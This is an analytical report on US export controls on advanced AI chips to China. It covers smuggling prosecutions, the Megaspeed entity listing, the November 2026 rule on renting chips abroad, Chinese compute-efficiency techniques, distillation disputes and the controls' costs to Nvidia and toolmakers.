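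SemiAnalysis also compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and has consistently found fewer in the data centres. Some of the missing chips may be in warehouses waiting for power, or in data centres whose owners have not disclosed them. On the other hand, the trade figures would not include a server that a Malaysian factory assembled from Taiwanese parts if China recorded it as Malaysian. It is therefore plausible that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but the figure of 1.5 gigawatts is much less certain.

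### How smugglers get chips to China

The main criminal cases describe similar methods. A buyer that looks legitimate orders servers from an American supplier, gives a false destination or end user, and ships the servers on to China with new paperwork.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company called SANDKYAN. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending 400 older A100 chips to China, using a sham property company in Tampa as the buyer.

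In a much larger case in March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting servers through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which they had allegedly bought by lying to the suppliers about who would use them.

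At $400,000 for eight chips, $2.5 billion buys about 50,000 chips. Even if all of them reached China, these cases together would involve fewer than 70,000 chips, less than a tenth of the lowest chip count implied by SemiAnalysis's figure. SemiAnalysis could still be right, since investigators probably catch only some smugglers and cases take years to build, but the criminal cases aren't enough to confirm an estimate in the high hundreds of thousands.

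### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Its case involves all three legal questions. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, that was probably lawful at the time. If its ultimate parent was in China, it needed a licence to buy them. If it sent them to China, that was smuggling.

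The US government took a long time to act. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), a news aggregator's timeline, says the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Rhodium Group cites later reports that Commerce paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce also reportedly held up for months a proposal to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it.

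The matter became a scandal in November 2026, when leaks revealed that Jensen Huang had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS announced Megaspeed's listing within hours of his return.

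The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including several Megaspeed affiliates. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The listing should stop Megaspeed from getting new chips, but it does not by itself remove the ones the company already has.

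### What Jensen Huang told Congress

In May 2025, at a trade show in Taipei, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He noted that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weigh nearly two tons, too much to carry off in a backpack. The criminal cases show that weight is a poor safeguard, because smugglers send servers as ordinary freight under false paperwork.

In the same month, according to AiSeek's timeline, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia would have learned from the request that the government was looking into a customer, though the request is not evidence that the customer smuggled anything. What officials told Nvidia, and when, is now in dispute. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company.

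On 1 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours and conceded that some chips had ended up in China. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

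Huang still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. He blamed a supply chain with many tiers, as Cirrone (2026) reports in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*. A server may pass through an assembler, a distributor and a data centre company before it reaches its user, and Nvidia deals directly with only some of them. Huang said that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof of smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The company had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating.

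Huang had strong commercial reasons to deny that smuggling happens, so his admission is good evidence that it does. It doesn't help much in estimating the scale, because it would be equally true whether the real amount was at the bottom of CNAS's range or matched SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts.

Senators often discussed smuggling and rental together. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complains of "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds." But until two weeks before the hearing, a Chinese developer who rented chips in Malaysia usually broke no American rule.

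### Buying through foreign subsidiaries

Without the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, a Chinese company could have bought advanced chips through a Malaysian subsidiary and put them in a data centre there.

The requirement was in doubt from May 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026. In the meantime, an exporter could argue that a requirement found only in an unenforced rule was itself unenforced, and BIS could answer that it had dropped only what was new in that rule. In the guidance, BIS took the latter position but let legitimate data centres keep the chips they already had, so some may have kept chips they got because the requirement was unclear.

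The requirement depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered, so it does not cover an independent Singapore company that buys chips to serve Chinese customers. Once subsidiaries could no longer count on buying chips, a Chinese developer could still rent the same computing power from such a company.

### Renting chips abroad

A renter sends its program and data to a distant data centre, runs the job there and collects the results. This works almost as well for training a model as owning the chips does. BIS did not treat renting as an export, so a Chinese company did not need a licence to rent chips it could not buy.

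Much of this business went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, which has more land and power to spare for data centres than Singapore. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. The engineers carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet would have taken months and might have attracted attention.

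Later reports described larger arrangements. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought. That month the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. In December it reported that Tencent had contracted for most of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka, Japan. In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

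Blackwell chips are better than any the United States licenses for sale to China, so renting them undermined the limits on chip quality as well as quantity.

Rental gives the United States more leverage than smuggling does. American officials can do little about a chip once it is in China, but they can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia or Japan that wants to buy more American chips. The November 2026 rule relies on this pressure.

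### The rule of November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 19 November, effective the same day. In its press release, BIS says that Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and that the rule was "written by" them. This is unusual for a BIS rule and fits Rhodium Group's account of Bessent taking over the lead from Commerce. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

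The rule regulates the shipment of chips that a data centre will rent out, without declaring the rental itself an export. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under US arms embargoes, or to their subsidiaries. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

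"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of processing performance used throughout the chip rules. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Each chip in a GB200 rack has a TPP of about 40,000, which gives the rack about 2.9 million, so just over four racks reach the threshold. The newer GB300 does more 4-bit arithmetic, and the highest value counts, so its TPP is about 60,000:

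| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Not sold in this form |
| GB200 | About 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| GB300 | About 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |

Every reported rental with a known number of chips would exceed the threshold. The table assumes that each of the 300 Malaysian servers held eight H100s and that each Blackwell chip had the B200's TPP of 36,000.

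| Rental | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting engineers' company, Malaysia | About 2,400 | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | Up to 15,000 | Up to 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | About 36,000 | 108 |

The threshold applies to all "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one large job among several connected buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites in Johor that each provided 7 million TPP to Chinese companies would need a licence if they were linked, because the threshold would apply to their total of 14 million, but not if they were separate.

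It's less clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer of a data centre separately or to all of them together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies", and law firms have summarised the threshold both ways. If BIS adds up all the Chinese customers, a data centre with ten of them could rent each only about 76 H100s' worth of computing power without a licence.

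A data centre operator that bought its chips to serve other customers, such as Malaysian banks, needs a licence if it later starts to provide more than the threshold to Chinese firms. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by putting the American chips inside a foreign-made server.

BIS gave operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence for rentals that already exceeded the threshold when the rule came out. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This could be a serious threat to a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips, but it would matter less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

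The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor can't. The exemption does not cover the limit on remote access, so the American company would need a licence if it expected to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese firms.

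BIS also warned the governments concerned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it listed include import restrictions and worse treatment under US export rules.

Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese users were legal. BIS had previously issued opinions that treated remote access as outside the export rules, so it may struggle to punish companies that relied on those opinions. It would have a stronger case where the chips' buyer was Chinese-owned, because that purchase already needed a licence.

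### What remains open

A Chinese company can still rent up to the threshold without a licence. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to do the 10²⁵ FLOP needed to train a model like Meituan's LongCat-2.0, or about half that if the developer used 8-bit numbers. This is too slow for a company trying to keep up with competitors, but the cluster would be useful for experiments and for post-training smaller models.

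A company could also rent just under the limit at many unconnected sites. Ten sites would give it more than 7,500 H100s. It couldn't easily use them for one large pre-training run, but it could use them for inference, including the inference that post-training needs. The H200 would suit inference better than the H100, because it has the same TPP but over 40% more memory bandwidth. The rule therefore restricts pre-training more tightly than inference.

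BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But some of the companies that run the largest recommender systems, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, also develop language models. The same chips can do both jobs, and an inspector can't tell which by counting servers. Enforcing the exception would require records of what the customer ran.

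The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and let its staff in Beijing use it remotely. American officials could at least inspect or close such a site, which they could not do in China.

Smuggling also still depends on enforcement. The new licence requirement should make it harder for smugglers to buy chips in the five listed countries. But Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, where a smuggler can still buy servers without a licence. The Texas and Florida cases both began with such purchases.

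### First effects

Suppliers reacted quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, the Korean outlet Chosun Biz reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators that had rented space to Chinese firms are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects.

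These reports cover only about two weeks. Suppliers may be holding back shipments until they have licences, in which case many orders could go ahead later. The attempts to sell chips are more telling, because they suggest that some operators don't expect to get a licence or to find other customers who will pay as much. Chinese firms will lose the computing power if the operators sell to American companies in the region, but some of the chips could end up in China if they sell to traders who don't ask questions.

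The rule came out days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, which gave Beijing an early chance to bargain over it. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance whatever the United States does. But Beijing has few ways to replace the lost rentals quickly, since Huawei already can't meet demand for its chips.

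## Getting more capability from less computing power

A Chinese developer that cannot buy or rent enough chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. It can train and run its models more efficiently, or train them on the outputs of a stronger American model. If these workarounds save enough compute, chip controls will do little to slow Chinese AI.

### Four ways to save compute

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need, but this overstates the saving because the dense model would probably be better. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a fairer comparison, in which a small mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, beat dense models trained with six to seven times as much compute. However, a developer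 must keep every parameter in memory, including those the model rarely uses, and China is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Developers can also use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles an H800's arithmetic speed and halves the memory needed. But an 8-bit number can have only 256 different values, so one unusually large number in a group can force the chip to round the others coarsely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes dividing the numbers into small groups, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. DeepSeek also added up the results at higher precision, because the chip's built-in method gave errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. In trial runs on smaller models, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) stayed within 0.25% of the loss in a 16-bit run.

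Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this computation, and the model must also keep a record of every earlier token in memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines two shortcuts. One merges the records of every few tokens and then uses only the most relevant merged records. The other merges many more tokens at a time and uses all the merged records. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic for each new token as the earlier V3.2, and 10% as much memory for its records. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a smaller part of the computation.

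The fourth method is to write code that keeps chips calculating while data moves over the slow links between them. When DeepSeek trained V3, exchanging data between machines took about as long as the calculations, so a chip that did one and then the other would have been idle about half the time. The engineers made each chip work on two pieces of the job at once, calculating for one while data for the other was in transit. Overlapping all the communication with calculation in this way could at most double the speed. They also sent each token to at most four machines, because the links between machines were less than a third as fast as those inside them.

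For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups so that a chip can start on one group while data for the next is arriving. Inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did without this overlap, and DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It calculates that V4-Pro needs only one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second, such as Huawei's Ascend 950, would therefore need about 163 gigabytes a second, and faster links would add little.

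### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek used all of these methods except sparse attention for V3, which it trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It reported the following costs, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
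| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is plausible for a single training run. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To do that in 2.664 million hours, each H800 had to perform about 340 trillion useful operations a second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported total, and concludes that DeepSeek's training was consistent with the known scaling laws.

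But $5.6 million was not the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek's engineers state that it excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, and DeepSeek would have needed far more money to buy the chips than to rent them for two months. The tests of 8-bit training show how quickly such costs add up. One compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on a model about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, for about a trillion tokens. The two runs would have taken:

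2 × 6 × 21 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about 8% of V3's pre-training for a single test of one idea. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the final run accounts for at most a fifth of the compute in such programmes. If it was a fifth here, the whole programme would have cost about $28 million at the same rental price.

Many people nevertheless took $5.6 million as the price of matching American AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, because investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which was a near-copy of the H100 but legal to sell to China under the 2022 rule. Some critics of the controls took V3 as proof that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence that the 2022 rule was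 weak than that Chinese developers can do without good chips.

### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The leading Chinese models of 2026 use the same methods more aggressively. The table shows their pre-training compute, calculated with the six-FLOP rule except for Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose figure is Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
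|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Not disclosed | About 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

V4-Flash shows the progress most clearly. In DeepSeek's own tests, it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks before post-training. It used about a quarter less compute than V3.

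Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts K3's "scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2, which means roughly that K2's methods would have needed 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same level. Moonshot attributes the gain to a more efficient form of attention, better reuse of information between the model's layers, better training data, and a design that uses only 16 of 896 experts for each token. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, also credited a training algorithm that he said gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Outsiders can download K3, but they would have to train comparison models to check either figure.

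Both companies now store many parameters as 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek's engineers note that this does not speed up the arithmetic on current chips, but it saves memory. At 16 bits, K3's parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 H100s. At 4 bits, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on 18 H100s. A company that serves many users needs more chips than this minimum. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips.

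### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models. DeepSeek used distillation to pass R1's reasoning skills on to V3. To make V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model.

The weaker model learns from the stronger one's answers and, if the developer can obtain them, the steps behind those answers. The developer can also use the stronger model to write new problems or grade the weaker model's attempts. The developer doesn't get the stronger model's parameters, so it still has to pre-train a capable model of its own.

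Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said it had traced the exchanges to the companies through network addresses and account data. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

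The dispute grew after Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

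Huang Zhenxin had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China insisted its AI industry had progressed independently. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days since Fable's release. Anthropic had actually launched Fable on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is still too short to develop the whole model, but Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs late in post-training.

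Other experts told the Trump administration that it had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The copyright objection is relevant to whether distillation is theft, but not to how much it helped. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, reportedly conceded that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question either. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges with Claude produced 5,000 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 17 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the 35 trillion that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume for K3's pre-training. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot in post-training, which took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, so unless Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's activity,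 distilling Claude is unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress.

Anthropic argues that people wrongly treat Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, because much of it depends on American models. It adds that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. The second claim is weak for the simplest kind of distillation. Training a model of K3's size once on 17 billion tokens would take:

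6 × 104 billion × 17 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10²² FLOP

At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s could do that in about seven and a half hours. The claim is stronger when a developer uses the American model to write or grade problems, because its own model must then generate many attempts. But blocking fraudulent accounts would do more against simple distillation than restricting chips would.

### Do efficiency gains cancel out the controls?

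Many critics go further and argue that the controls caused the efficiency gains. They say that Chinese developers could not get enough chips, so they had to find ways to use the ones they had more efficiently, and that these methods let them build strong models anyway. On this view, the controls failed and may even have made Chinese developers more formidable.

American laboratories can use the same methods on more chips. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers and has released its V4 code for overlapping calculation and communication on Nvidia chips. Rhodium Group expects American firms to have six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027 if controls are not tightened. If a Chinese firm invented a method that tripled what each chip achieves, the effective gap would fall from six times to two, then return to six once American firms adopted the method. American firms may gain less from methods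 designed for weak hardware, since chips connected by fast links already spend less time waiting for data.

This reply works only if the aim is to preserve an American lead. A threefold gain makes a given capability, such as carrying out a particular kind of cyberattack, easier for China to reach even if American firms gain just as much.

Efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed to reach an old level of capability more than the compute needed to set a new one. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about four times as much compute as V4-Flash, though it could have stopped at Flash and saved compute. K3 probably took about seven times as much compute as V3. Chinese developers have combined efficiency gains with growing compute, which suggests they still regard compute as a limit.

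Serving users takes compute too. Within 48 hours of K3's launch, demand had nearly reached the limit of Moonshot's cluster, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* attributes the pause to a shortage of compute. More efficient attention should reduce the compute needed for each token, but it also makes longer tasks practical, and those use more tokens. DeepSeek's engineers give longer tasks as a reason for making attention more efficient.

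A chip shortage can also slow the search for efficient methods. DeepSeek needed large test runs to find out whether 8-bit training worked, and a developer with fewer chips can test fewer such ideas. A shortage gives engineers more reason to look for ways to save compute but less compute for testing them, so it could either speed up or slow down efficiency gains overall.

### Would the methods have come anyway?

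Most of the main methods are older than the chip controls, which began in October 2022. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) traces mixture-of-experts layers to work published in 2017. Google described *GLaM* (2021), a family of such models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters, ten months before the controls. OpenAI published a form of sparse attention in 2019, and Nvidia had already built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 when the controls began. DeepSeek and Moonshot improved these methods and made them work at a larger scale, but any company with a large computing bill has reason to do that, even without controls.

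The argument that scarcity drove DeepSeek's efficiency gains is stronger for methods that address a handicap the controls created. The H800's main handicap was slower links between chips inside the same machine. A common training technique, tensor parallelism, splits each calculation among several chips and depends heavily on those links. DeepSeek's engineers reduced V3's memory use enough to train it without tensor parallelism, which would have been less valuable on H100s. Their method for hiding slow communication between machines is weaker evidence, because those links were commonly no faster in H100 clusters.

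Comparing companies would help separate the two explanations. If scarcity drives innovation, developers with few chips should improve their efficiency faster than similar developers with many. ByteDance, which planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, should then have made smaller efficiency gains than DeepSeek. American laboratories should have made even smaller gains, but they rarely publish enough about their training for anyone to check.

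Even if scarcity did cause some of the gains, they would have to be large to make up for the missing chips. Suppose the controls halved Moonshot's compute, and that with plenty of chips it would have made K3 twice as efficient as K2 instead of 2.5 times. Scarcity would then have made it 1.25 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, leaving it with:

0.5 × 1.25 ≈ 63% of the effective compute it would have had without controls

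To break even, scarcity would have had to double its efficiency.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could provide a better test. Some Chinese developers will probably lose most of their rented chips, while others own theirs and will lose little. If those that lose chips then improve their efficiency faster than the rest, and faster than they did before, that would be good evidence that scarcity causes innovation. If they only release fewer or weaker models, that would suggest that most of the efficiency gains would have come without scarcity.

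## What the controls cost American firms

Premise 2 of the "messy middle" argument is that the controls cost American firms sales and push China to replace American chips. American firms face four kinds of cost: lost sales, written-off inventory, a weaker position in future markets, and Chinese retaliation. Company accounts give exact figures only for the written-off inventory. The size of the other three depends on what would have happened without the controls.

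### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia breaks down its revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. The annual figures in the table come from its annual report, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the half-year figures come from its report for the quarter to July 2026.

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
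| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Until then the controls had mostly changed which chips Nvidia sold in China, though it might have sold even more without them. The fall came after April 2025, when the H20 began to need a licence. If Chinese revenue had grown as fast as revenue from everywhere else that year, the difference would have been:

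25.0 × (196.3 ÷ 105.4) − 19.7 ≈ $27 billion

Keeping China's share at 19% would have brought Nvidia another $27 billion or so in the first half of the following year. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that Chinese demand would have kept pace with the American boom and that Nvidia could have made the extra chips.

Nvidia gave a more direct measure at the time, saying it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025 and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next one. It sold no H20s to China in that quarter, but its data-centre revenue still grew 56% from a year earlier, to $41.1 billion (Fortune, 2025).

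The headquarters measure can overstate or understate sales to China. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers was $7.9 billion, but its shipments of data-centre Hopper chips to China were worth less than $0.9 billion. The rest would include gaming cards and goods delivered outside China. If a Chinese server maker fills an order for a foreign company, Nvidia counts the sale as Chinese.

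But when a Malaysian company buys chips and rents them to ByteDance, Nvidia still makes the sale and records it as Malaysian. Nvidia also gets paid for chips that smugglers later take to China. If SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to 750,000 Blackwell chips, they would have cost about $37.5 billion at $400,000 per eight-chip server, and much of that would have gone to Nvidia. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore in tension, because the more American chips reach Chinese developers despite the controls, the less the controls cost Nvidia.

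### Written-off stock

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on its H20 chip in the quarter to April 2025, for chips it had made and parts it had agreed to buy. ITIF and Brookings both give $5.5 billion, which was Nvidia's first estimate. The charge lowered Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by about five percentage points for the first half of its fiscal year.

Nvidia took a smaller charge of $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of 2026. AMD wrote off about $800 million in 2025 on the MI308, its chip for China, and estimated that the licence requirement would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year, or about 4% of its total. It later recovered some of this by getting licences and selling MI308s it had written off.

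Adding these write-offs to lost sales would count the chips' production cost twice. If a chip cost $40 to make and would have sold for $100, its maker loses $100, not $140, when the sale falls through.

### Chip-equipment makers

The American toolmakers depend more on China than Nvidia does. Lam Research got 42% of its revenue from China in the year to June 2024, and Applied Materials got 37% in the year to October 2024.

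Lam predicted in October 2022 that the new controls would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. But China's share of its revenue rose after the controls, from 31% the year before. The rise fits the stockpiling that Dylan Patel and Greg Allen described to ChinaTalk. Lam probably lost sales of its most advanced machines, but other Chinese orders more than made up for them, at least for a time.

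That makes the toolmakers' later figures hard to interpret. China's share of Lam's revenue fell to 34% in the year to June 2025. The controls may have caused some of that fall, and some may have occurred because customers had already bought several years' worth of machines.

### How much of the loss did Beijing cause?

In August 2025 the US government granted licences for some H20 sales, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy, citing security concerns. Nvidia made about $60 million under those licences, according to its annual report. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) is therefore nearly right that Nvidia "never sold any H20 chips" after the reversal.

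The H200 has done little better. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 none had received a chip. President Trump said this was "because they chose not to". *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first H200s had arrived by late July. Nvidia says it has shipped only a fraction of what its licences allow because the Chinese government restricted the sales. But it also describes the licences as covering "small amounts", so the US licences limited sales too. Nvidia's forecasts have since assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

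The table divides the responsibility by period.

| Period | What Washington allowed | What Beijing allowed | Main cause of lost AI chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2025 | Weaker chips, such as the H800 and then the H20 | Purchases of these chips | US limits on better chips |
| April to July 2025 | No H20s without a licence, and no licences granted | Purchases of the H20 | US policy |
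| August 2025 to January 2026 | Some H20s under licence | Very few purchases | Beijing for the H20, Washington for better chips |
| February to December 2026 | Small numbers of H200s under licence | Very few purchases | Beijing for most licensed H200s, Washington for Blackwell |

Beijing's refusal may be a result of the controls. Brookings argues that Chinese officials learned from the H20 that the United States would keep changing the rules, so they would not let their AI industry depend on a chip that Washington could withdraw again. If so, the controls also indirectly caused the later losses.

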